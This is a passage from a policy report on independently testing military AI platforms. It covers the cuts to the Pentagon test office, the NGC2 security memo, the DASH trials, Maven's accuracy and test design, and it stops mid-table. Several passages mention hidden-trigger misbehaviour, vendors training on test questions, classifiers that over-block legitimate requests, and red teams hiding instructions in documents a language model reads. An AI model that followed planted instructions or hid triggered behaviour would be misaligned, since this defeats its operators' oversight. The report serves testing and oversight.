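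One way to identify a conflict of interest is to ask whether the checker would gain or lose money if the result changed. In 2024, Scale's results could at least have pleased or annoyed its partners. By 2026, Scale clearly stood to gain or lose money from any test that covered its own agents or Meta's models. However, the one-year test contract came before Meta's purchase and these large sales, and there is no public evidence that Scale favoured anyone. The greater worry is that the test may stay in use after the contract ends. If the department still uses Scale's questions, a company that now sells AI to the department, and is half owned by a model maker, knows the answers to a test its competitors have to take.

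It also helps to ask whether anyone else could notice a biased result. The department could keep the test questions itself, replace some regularly and pay a second team to re-mark a sample of the answers. It could also bar Scale from testing anything that Scale or Meta sells. American procurement rules have long restricted companies from evaluating their own or a competitor's offers without safeguards. But GAO found that agencies also buy more advanced AI through agreements outside the main procurement regulations, so the contract itself may need to include that protection.

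### The American test office after the cuts

Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Some of the 126 were vacant, but accounts differ on how many. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 106 filled posts, while a defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The order also ended all contractor support within seven days.

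GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial but uneven recovery to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The team that assesses cyber security had nine posts, one fewer than before the order, but land warfare had five, down from 19. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That directorate was a natural place to handle questions about AI.

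The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they did not know. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work, and they lost access to test data for about two months because the data was with a support contractor whose work had stopped.

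The staff warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO reported this as a risk and identified no case of it. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would document such a case has shrunk.

Fast-track purchases get even less attention. The law requires the office to oversee programmes that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion to buy, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). An AI platform that grows through small contracts might stay below both figures for years. The "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner, falls outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such efforts, and its staff feared that the armed services might use this route to avoid operational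 testing.

Hegseth's memo gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Anonymous sources told Defense News that senior leaders were also angry because the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. The department sent GAO only technical comments on its report. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the analysis behind the savings and argued that the department was breaking a new legal duty to request enough money for the office to do its work (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

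By then the office had removed its annual reports from public view, including old ones that had been online for years. Readers now need a military identity card. An official justified the removal by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That fear is reasonable for a large collection of documents, but the office had written these reports for the public, and the law requires an unclassified version that anyone may circulate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has archived the reports and oversight lists, so outsiders can still look up whether a programme was on a list.

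### The Responsible AI Division and ten projects

The department has a separate group for AI, the Responsible AI Division of its AI office. In February 2026, only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to a Military Times report on GAO's October review. The council where different parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

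Even at full strength, the division would be less independent than the operational test office. Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust, partly through testing and monitoring. It belongs to the office that promotes AI across the department and signed the $500 million deal with Scale. In August 2025 that office moved down a level, and it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed, and under the January 2026 strategy it includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses.

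GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including some projects that recognise targets automatically. Most respondents had at least begun to follow the department's six "tenets" for responsible AI, which cover areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring. But four of the ten projects had no requirements that matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations.

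The six who found risks are probably the least worrying, because a careful team ought to find some. The four projects without matching requirements are a bigger problem for a tester, who needs a written requirement to test against. Ten selected projects out of 378 cannot show how common these findings are. The GAO official who led the review told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, and that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding instructions (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

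The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its AI officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. Hegseth's general answer to such concerns, as he put it in a January speech, is that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An army that fields a useful system a year late may indeed lose people it could have saved.

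Speed and independent testing conflict less if testers join a programme at the start, when faults are cheap to fix. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines, including involving testers earlier and testing in short cycles. GAO reported that the department agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross say in their letter that the department had addressed none of them by August.

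### Britain and NATO

British defence relies heavily on people inside the organisations that use AI to oversee it. Under JSP 936, senior officers answer for responsible AI in their own part of defence. Their report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), calls good governance fundamental to a culture of responsible AI that society will accept. These officers can get access and bring about changes, but they have limited managerial independence because they work for the organisations that want the systems.

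British military aviation has more independent oversight. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority after an inquiry condemned the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. Britain does not seem to have a similar regulator for military AI, or a close counterpart to the American test office, which must by law report operational test results to Congress.

Britain has also had a version of the Scale AI problem for more than 20 years. QinetiQ, the company created when Britain privatised most of its defence research agency, runs many of the defence ministry's test ranges under a long contract and also sells the ministry equipment and services. At privatisation, Britain kept a smaller laboratory in government, partly to have advisers with nothing to sell.

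NATO mostly leaves testing to its members. Its Data and AI Review Board, made up of representatives from member countries, began work in 2023 on a certification standard for responsible AI. In its revised 2024 AI strategy, NATO called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance. NATO does not appear to have published test results for its own version of Maven Smart System. It could use American evidence about the software, but NATO's settings, users and data are different, and a small member country may have no team able to repeat the tests.

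### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the checker gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The vendor performs a task it has chosen | The feature exists and has worked at least once | How often it fails |
| Query access | The checker sends inputs and sees outputs | Error rates on the checker's own inputs, and some forbidden requests that get through | How the rest of the platform behaves |
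| Test copy | A working installation to attack, overload and disconnect | Whether an approval step holds under attack or when the network fails | Whether the installation in service is set up the same way |
| Configuration and logs | The settings, accounts and records of the installation in service | Which controls are on, whom they bind and what users did | Whether an officer really looked before approving |
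| Model internals | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its internal activity | Some causes of failure, and some behaviour that ordinary queries would miss | How a military unit uses the model |

More access in this table is not always better, because the access a tester needs depends on the claim. A tester can learn nothing about Palantir's approval step from Claude's weights. To check that step, the tester needs a test copy to attack, and then the configuration of the real installation to confirm that the settings match. If the claim is that a model never helps with a certain task, a tester with query access can disprove it by getting one bad answer, but might miss misbehavior that appears only after a rare phrase no tester thinks to type. Access to the internals improves the chance of finding such a trigger, although nobody can yet read a large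 model completely.

A weakness of query access is that the vendor may be able to read the test questions. If it trained the next version of its model on them, even by accident, the test would lose its value. Palantir's promise that outside model companies cannot see what users type therefore protects test questions as well as military secrets.

Information that a vendor withholds can also change a checker's conclusion. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring catches nearly all misuse of its model, but the public version of the report omits a dozen cases that the monitoring missed. A reviewer who read only that version would probably be impressed, but might decide that the monitoring was weak after seeing the omitted cases.

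Such an omission isn't necessarily dishonest, because a company may have good security reasons to withhold examples of how its monitoring fails. But the most sensitive examples are also the ones a checker most needs to see.

METR was also able to publish criticism that Anthropic probably did not welcome, but readers still have to trust METR's description of examples they cannot see. The same would be true of a classified test of a targeting platform. At best, the public could read that a tester with security clearance had seen the evidence and was not convinced.

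### What stands in the way

Military secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, because realistic test data may reveal what a sensor can see or which targets interest a headquarters. The usual remedy is to use testers with security clearances, but they also need secure rooms and data storage, and the operational test office was short of both in 2025. GAO suggested that the government might need its own store of test data so that testers would not lose access again if a contract lapsed.

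Trade secrets are a harder problem because the vendor may have a legitimate objection to sharing them. A model's weights are very valuable to a thief or a competitor, so a vendor would have good reason to refuse to show them to a contractor like Scale, in which Meta owns nearly half the shares. Government employees with nothing to sell are easier to trust, and they could work on the vendor's premises and leave with their findings but no copy of the model.

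According to GAO, the government's rights to data and software can also depend on who paid to develop them, so a platform built with private money may come with narrow rights. Some agencies buy AI as a service, where the vendor keeps the model and supplies its outputs. The agency then has no copy to test unless the contract provides one. Under Palantir's standard British cloud terms, a customer that doesn't negotiate gets little access.

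New contract language could help a little. In October 2026 the department issued standard clauses for buying language models, meant to enforce President Trump's order against "woke" AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that officials may ask a vendor about training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the risk. The clauses concern truthfulness and political neutrality, but an official worried about a targeting tool could use the same documents. However, the clauses give officials only a right to request information, not a right to test. The vendor also has 15 business days to respond to a notice about a bad output, which may be acceptable for a biased essay but is very slow if software is mislabelling lorries.

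A contract for the claim about strike orders would have to go further. It might give the armed force's testers:

- a working copy of each version before it enters service, with the same settings as the real installation
- permission to attack that copy, including with forbidden requests, without warning the vendor what they will try
- complete logs, including the actions of service accounts
- the same rights over every outside model in the platform, since Palantir cannot grant access to Claude on its own
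- freedom to report the results to commanders and legislators without the vendor's approval.

A vendor will charge for some of this and may refuse the rest, especially if the customer is small. Contracting officers could learn from each other which terms vendors have accepted. But GAO found that the department was not systematically collecting such lessons, including those about contract terms on data rights and testing, because its policies did not require it to. The department agreed to change this.

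If the government set the tests and controlled the test equipment, vendors could not each pick the test that suited them. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness", a common system for testing any vendor's AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) gives the programme's name as MYSTIC DEPOT. The government would define the criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

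Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reports that the requested harness should compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, and measure the workload on the people. It should also simulate a failing network, run automated attacks on the models and give no vendor a systematic advantage. Such a harness could test whether Claude and a competitor's model, each paired with the same officers, catch the same wrong targets. It would still need a copy of the platform to plug into, so it could not replace the contract terms. If a company that also sells military AI built it, the department would face the same difficulty it had with Scale, unless it kept control of the questions and the marking.

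Proposals were due on 24 March. No contract award appears to have become public since then, but the Defense Innovation Unit may have chosen a company without announcing it.

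## Testing approvals, permissions, logs and stop functions

Approval steps, permissions, logs and stop buttons are ordinary software functions, so a tester with a working copy of the platform can check them without understanding the AI inside it. Most of the work is finding every way an action can happen and trying each one.

### Trying to send an unapproved order

In the example of the parked lorry, the claim was that no strike order leaves the platform until an authorised officer has approved the target. A tester should start with the settings and list every way of sending an order. The button on the target board is the obvious one, but a tablet, an automation, an AI agent or another company's software may be able to trigger the same function. A greyed-out button doesn't show that the other routes are blocked. The platform's server has to refuse any unapproved order, however it arrives.

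The tester then tries to break the rule in ways that staff might, by accident or under pressure. An analyst tries to approve their own nomination. An officer approves the lorry and somebody then edits the coordinates, which should cancel the approval. The network drops halfway through an approval, or a user tries to reuse yesterday's approval for a lorry that has since moved. Professional penetration testers should also try to break the rule, with permission to misuse accounts and connections in ways ordinary users would not think of.

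The platform fails the test if even one unapproved order gets through. The tester should check for such orders at the receiving end, for instance in a simulator that stands in for the aircraft, because the sender's screen might show "blocked" while the message goes out anyway. The test also needs some properly approved orders, which must arrive. Otherwise a platform with a broken link to the aircraft would get a perfect score, because no orders would get through.

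Testers need accounts of every kind because some controls apply only to certain users. Palantir's checkpoints, for example, are prompts that ask users to justify an action. If an administrator applies a checkpoint to an organisation, the software prompts the organisation's members but not its guests. In a coalition headquarters, a visiting officer might therefore never see a prompt that American colleagues see. A tester who used only American accounts would miss this problem, which the administrator can often avoid by applying the checkpoint to an area of the data instead.

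### Permissions across connected applications

To test permissions, the tester needs a list of who should be able to see and do what. Suppose an intelligence analyst is allowed to read reports from a secret source and a logistics clerk is not. The tester plants a fake report containing an invented place name, logs in as the clerk and searches every connected application for the name. The tester should check the AI assistant especially carefully, because it may have wider permissions than its user and could repeat the name in a summary. If the name appears anywhere, the permission has failed, even if the clerk cannot open the report. The tester should also withdraw the analyst's access and time how long the report stays visible in each application.

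Software can enforce permissions correctly and still let in the wrong people if nobody keeps the permissions up to date. *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), by the department's inspector general, examined Advana, a data store with AI tools, which the department's AI office runs. Advana collects data from 437 other systems. Twenty-nine privileged users could change the settings of those connections or affect how the data was processed, but the access forms for 26 of them did not support that level of access. Many forms lacked signatures, and 14 contractors' forms gave expiry dates that had passed, in one case in May 2019. The auditors acknowledged that some of those contractors may still have needed their access.

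The AI office replied that it already reviewed privileged users every month, but those reviews evidently had not corrected the forms. The office also said that more than 10,000 users could manage connections, which was too many to review. The auditors answered that they meant only the few users with security functions. That is fair, but a tester should still find out what the other users can change.

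### The Army's NGC2 prototype

The best public example of these functions failing in a military platform is the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which gives soldiers and commanders shared data from sensors, vehicles and other units. On 18 July 2025, the Army awarded a $100 million prototype deal to a team led by Anduril, whose partners included Palantir and Microsoft (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025).

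Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli wrote a blunt internal memo about the prototype. Chiulli was the authorising official for NGC2 and chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Stone (2025) gave a fuller account for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. The system also kept no log of what users did. "We cannot see what users are doing," he wrote. Together, these faults meant that someone could read secret material they were not entitled to see, and nobody could establish this afterwards.

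His third complaint was that the platform hosted other companies' applications without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessing. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain "persistent undetectable access", and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He attributed the problems to what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system", according to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

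Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, whose shares fell 7.5% on the day of the Reuters report, said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the Army had helped the programme office and the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He told Reuters in early October that many fixes had taken days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials also said that an exercise on 15 September had gone ahead "without delay" (dev.ua, *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*).

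All this is plausible. Security reviews exist to find faults while a system is still a prototype, and some of these may have been quick to repair. But the public evidence for the repairs consists of statements from the Army and Anduril, and an exercise can start on time whether or not the repairs worked. A retest in which the same kinds of account tried and failed to open the same data would be better evidence, but neither organisation appears to have published one. The access problem also may not have been completely solved. Later in October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the senior officer for Army networks, still described attribute-based access control, which compares labels on the data with facts about the user, as something the Army wanted to achieve (GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*). He was talking about Army data in general, so NGC2 may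 have been further ahead.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the draft defence bill would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary sent Congress a report.

NGC2 has grown quickly since then. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, the shared data source for all applications, with components from Palantir and Raft (U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026)). By August NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The Army plans to give the full system to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

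Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational system. If so, the Army has answered Chiulli's third complaint. They also said that monitoring tools had spotted unusual behaviour in one application during recent testing and quarantined it automatically. This is encouraging, but one case does not show how many compromised applications the tools would miss, and Axios did not report whether this one was compromised. Army evaluators who studied an exercise in January and February 2026 did not review the system's vulnerabilities, leaving that to later events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026).

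### Why each vendor's own test is not enough

Palantir's reply could be true. Its own software may have had no vulnerabilities even if any NGC2 user could open everything, because access depends on how the parts are connected. A user might log in through one company's software, reach data held by a second and view it on a third company's map. Each company could test its own part thoroughly without anyone testing the whole route from login to map.

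With 40 applications there are 780 possible pairs, far too many to test by hand every time one changes. A common data layer should help, because if every application gets its data there, testers can concentrate on 40 connections. But this only works if applications don't keep their own copies of the data. A map application that stored yesterday's secret reports could keep showing them to a clerk after the data layer had started blocking the clerk's access. Planting a report helps testers find such faults because they don't need to know in advance which application is responsible.

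Somebody therefore has to be responsible for testing the assembled platform, and it can't be a vendor who answers only for its own component. In this case it was Chiulli, a U.S. Army official with the authority to see everything. The Army has since listed him as its acting chief information officer, so the memo does not seem to have hurt his career. But the public learned of his findings only because someone leaked them.

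### What the log keeps

A log of strike approvals should let an auditor recover what the officer saw on screen as well as the approval itself. According to Palantir's *Review checkpoint records*, the company's checkpoint records keep the user, the time, the justification, references to the items involved and the exact wording of the prompt, even if an administrator edits the prompt later. But the list does not include a copy of the evidence the user saw.

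Palantir's audit log can also record which data the platform loaded for the user, but a reference to that data may not show what the user saw. Suppose an officer approves a lorry as a target at 14:02, when its label reads "military", and an analyst corrects the label to "civilian" at 14:10. An auditor who follows the reference a week later might find the corrected label and blame the officer for ignoring it. The log needs to keep either a screenshot or the version of each item that was on the screen.

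The earlier test, in which an absent auditor reconstructs events from the log, can also check whether the log shows what each officer saw. Staff work through an hour of scripted actions while a separate device records their screens. Before handing over the log, the tester changes some of the underlying records. The auditor then reconstructs the actions and what each officer saw, and the tester compares the answers with the recording. The log fails if an action is missing or the auditor reconstructs a screen wrongly.

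The tester should also try to alter and delete log entries. Palantir describes its log storage as append-only. Customers can copy new entries to their own security system, usually within about 15 minutes, so that the platform's administrators cannot tamper with the only record. Exports inside the platform are easier to interrupt, because an administrator can pause them or set them to discard old entries. Palantir also warns that a user can fake the field that identifies the machine a request came from, so investigators should not rely on that field alone.

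### Settings an administrator can change

Someone who can switch off the approval step does not need to attack it, so the tester should list every setting that affects approvals, permissions, logs and stop commands. The list should include the accounts that can change each setting, including any that belong to the vendor's support staff.

With the commander's agreement, an administrator then switches off the approval step on the test copy, sends one practice order and switches the step back on, all within a minute. The log should show both changes, with the old and new values, the time and the administrator's name. Someone other than the administrator should also receive an alert. If the change leaves no trace, the platform fails the test. A nightly comparison of settings would miss the change, because the approval step would be back on by then.

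Palantir's list of events that can trigger a checkpoint includes assigning a role to somebody and changing the approval policy in two of its development tools. Those policies govern changes to code and data pipelines, not strikes. The list does not include editing a checkpoint or exempting a group from one. The audit log may well record such changes, and a tester can find out in a few minutes by making one and checking the log. An armed force might reasonably require two people to approve changes to the most serious settings.

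### Stopping and recalling

Suppose the officer approves the strike and then sees civilians gathering around the lorry. If the order is still in the platform, cancelling it should be simple. If it has gone to an aircraft, a second message has to arrive before the pilot releases the missile. After release, it may be impossible to stop the strike. A claim that "operators can stop the system at any time" therefore cannot be tested until the vendor or the customer specifies the point after which a strike can no longer be stopped.

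The tester measures the time from the officer's click until the simulated aircraft acknowledges the recall, first on a good network, then on a slow one, then on one that loses messages. The officer's screen may show "recalled" when the platform has only sent the recall, or the recall may arrive before the order it cancels. Perhaps worst, an order may stay in a queue during an outage, and the platform may send it when the connection returns an hour later, long after the officer cancelled it.

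A recall can't reach equipment that has lost its connection, so the tester has to check what the equipment does by itself. The customer should decide beforehand whether it stops, waits or carries on, and after how many seconds. Stopping is not always safe, because a missile defence system that shut down whenever it lost its link could get people killed. An AI agent needs a similar test. The tester stops it halfway through a task and checks whether the data changes afterwards, because the agent may already have handed jobs to other software.

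Bad connections are normal in the field. About 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment had "semi-frequent connectivity issues". Some hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform.

The Army had tried to prepare for this. It says its exercise in May included cyber and electromagnetic attacks. Army evaluators had judged the communications equipment "resilient and effective" in early 2026, but GAO reports that they had not fully stressed it and planned more tests on degraded networks. These accounts don't mention a test of a stop or recall command. The Army may have done one without publicising it, but a test on an office network wouldn't show whether the command works in the conditions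 those soldiers met.

### The two error rates of a filter

Safeguard classifiers, which screen requests and outputs for forbidden uses, are harder to test than an approval button because they will always make some mistakes. They can miss forbidden requests or block legitimate ones. Testers have to count the two kinds of error separately, because a vendor can reduce either one by letting the other rise.

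Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests a day, and 10 of them break the rules. Suppose also that the classifier misses one in 10 forbidden requests and wrongly blocks one in 100 legitimate ones.

| | Forbidden requests (10) | Legitimate requests (9,990) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9 | about 100 |
| Let through | 1 | about 9,890 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise its filter as 99% accurate, but a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate, because only about one request in 1,000 should be blocked. About 8% of the alarms from the vendor's filter would be real, so reviewers would spend most of their time on false ones and might stop paying attention.

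Blocking a legitimate request can be dangerous in a headquarters. An officer who asks how far fragments will fly may be planning to protect a hospital, and a classifier trained mainly on civilian conversations might block the question. Legitimate test requests should come from real military work and include many that sound alarming. Forbidden test requests should cover every prohibited use, and each use should be scored separately, because a classifier could have a good average score while catching nearly all requests for surveillance and almost none about autonomous weapons.

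Before the test, at least two people who know the rules should independently label every request. They will disagree about some, including requests that might fall under OpenAI's ban on intentionally tracking Americans. Those requests belong in a separate group, because neither blocking nor allowing them is clearly a mistake.

A fixed set of questions also makes a classifier look more effective than it is, since real offenders can try again after a refusal. Skilled testers should spend a set number of hours trying to get forbidden requests through, including tasks spread over several messages, and report those results separately. They also need to check what happens when the classifier crashes or loses its connection. If requests then go through unscreened, the error rates apply only while the classifier is running. The rates of misses and wrongful blocks should come from the same version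 at the same sensitivity setting. Otherwise, a vendor could quote the misses from a strict setting and the wrongful blocks from a lenient one.

### Tests and evidence

| Function | Test | Evidence to keep | Typical false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Try to send unapproved orders by every route and from every type of account | Settings, list of attempts, messages at the receiving end | "The button is greyed out" |
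| Permissions | Plant a fake secret and look for it in every application, then withdraw access and look again | Access list, search results, time until access ended | "Our component has no vulnerabilities" |
| Log | Have an absent auditor reconstruct a scripted hour | The log, the screen recordings, the auditor's answers | "We log every action" |
| Settings | Switch a control off and on again within a minute | Old and new values, name, time, alert | "Only administrators can change that" |
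| Stop and recall | Send the command over good, slow and broken links | Time of click, time of acknowledgement, any later activity | "The screen says recalled" |
| Filter | Mix forbidden and legitimate requests, then let skilled testers attack | Labels, both error rates, version and sensitivity setting | "It is 99% accurate" |

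## Testing the AI outside the vendor's demonstration

An AI model that labels lorries or proposes strikes will always get some cases wrong, so a tester needs to know how often it is wrong, in what way and under which conditions. Even a completely honest demonstration by the vendor can't show this, because the vendor controls nearly everything that affects the result.

In a demonstration, the vendor normally picks a scenario that the software handles well and supplies clean video from a working camera. The vendor also decides whether labelling a tractor as a missile launcher counts as a mistake. A practised operator runs the software over a stable office network, and no enemy has painted the target lorry white or parked a decoy beside it. A unit at war may have none of these advantages, and a model that copes without one of them may fail without several.

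All this is reasonable for a sales presentation, but it becomes a problem when a buyer treats the presentation as a measurement.

### What the Air Force's DASH trials measured

The US Air Force's DASH trials in 2025 were a much better test than a vendor's demonstration, because the Air Force ran them and judged the results. They compared AI tools from several companies against human battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

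In the first round, in April, crews worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid recommendations, with errors "on par with human error". But the crews used the software second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Giving half of them the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

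The second round, in July, was about matching weapons to targets. The AI produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). However, Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. An officer who had not checked the weather could easily miss that error.

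Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account of this round, again describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Claude's remarks don't contradict this, since people make unworkable plans too, but none of these accounts gives the crews' error rate. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, somebody would have to find the 90 unworkable options in every 300.

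Henley adds that one change to the algorithm would have raised this tool's score above 90%. That may be true, but developers who know which answers were wrong can often find a change that corrects them. Only a test on new problems would show whether the change had improved the tool.

The most impressive result came from the third round, in September. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for plans by people, who took around 19 minutes. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the published figures leave out the other tools.

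Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, acknowledged other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and one hour to solve them. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real data is classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the text for its software. A headquarters may not have anyone to do that during a battle.

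The third round also did little to test the weakness Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

The biggest gap in the public record is how the plans were scored. Both accounts of the third round attribute the results to the Air Force, but neither explains who marked the plans, what made a plan valid or whether the markers knew which plans came from a machine. A marker who knows this may be too generous to the new software or too hard on it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance specialists were partners in the trials, so the method may well have been careful, but outsiders cannot check it.

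The 97% figure is good evidence that AI can turn well-prepared data into workable plans faster than people under stress, but it does not apply to any platform in service. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round that had some features of a stronger test. Veteran operators from the Air Force's battle laboratory designed the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. The government also owned the software that connected the competing tools. But vendors saw measurements from each trial as it happened, which helps them improve a prototype. A final score should therefore come from new scenarios, run after the vendors have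 stopped making changes. Henley gives no accuracy figures.

### Maven's accuracy depended on the place

The best known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. In tests, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. The models have probably improved since, but no newer comparison appears to be public.

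Even in 2024 these figures were of limited use to a commander, because they were given without the conditions they applied to. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. An average of 50% would have been wrong in both countries. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, so a unit that moves to a new region can't expect a quick fix.

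Testers have to count misses and false alarms separately. In Maven, an analyst checks the boxes that the software draws around objects, which should remove many false alarms, but an analyst who looks only at the boxes will not notice a lorry that the software has missed.

### Designing an independent test

The tester and the unit that will use the platform should first write down the conditions of use. For the lorry detector, these would include the region, the season, the camera and its height, the types of vehicle, the quality of the video link and the enemy's usual tricks. The document should also list conditions that the test leaves out, such as heavy snow, because the result will not apply to them.

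Next, the testers collect material that the vendor has not seen. They should film different vehicles in different places, with a satellite tracker in each vehicle so that they know exactly which one was where. Unused frames from the flights that supplied the training data are not enough, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The vendor should get a few practice examples, because otherwise the software might fail over a trivial problem such as the file format. The testers should keep the rest on equipment that the vendor cannot read data from.

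The testers then vary the weather, data quality, attempts to deceive the system, and network conditions, first one at a time and then together. A detector might work in rain or with compressed video but fail with both. Testing every combination would take too long, so testers can use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing the most informative combinations. They can simulate some conditions, but they should also film a few real rainstorms to check whether simulated rain causes the same mistakes.

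Testing whether the platform can be deceived works best as a contest. A separate team should be free to build decoys, hide lorries under nets and put civilian markings on military vehicles. It should see the results and try again, as an enemy would. If the platform includes a language model, the team can also plant a false report or hide an instruction in a document the model will read. Language models sometimes follow such instructions because they do not reliably distinguish data from commands.

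To test network loss, the testers can reuse the slow and broken links from the recall test and also deliver some messages an hour late. The software should usually warn that its information is out of date. If it gives a lorry's old position as the current one, the testers should count that as an error.

Testers have to write the scoring rules before the first trial. For a detector, the rules should settle whether "lorry" is a correct label for a fuel tanker, and whether missing a lorry is as serious as labelling a school bus as a target. For plans, experienced officers can agree on a list of faults that make a plan unusable. Two of them then mark every plan without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a third settles any disagreement. The report should include how often the two markers disagreed, because if they differ over a third of the plans, a five-point gap between software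 and people is very weak evidence of a real difference. The score should also count cases in which the software gives no answer. Otherwise a vendor could raise the score by making the software skip hard cases.

If the test compares the software with people, they should have proper training for the task and the same information as the software.

Finally, the testers report a result for each condition. The table below uses invented numbers for a test with 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian lorries.

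| Condition | Lorries of each kind | Military lorries found | Civilian lorries labelled military |
|---|---|---|---|
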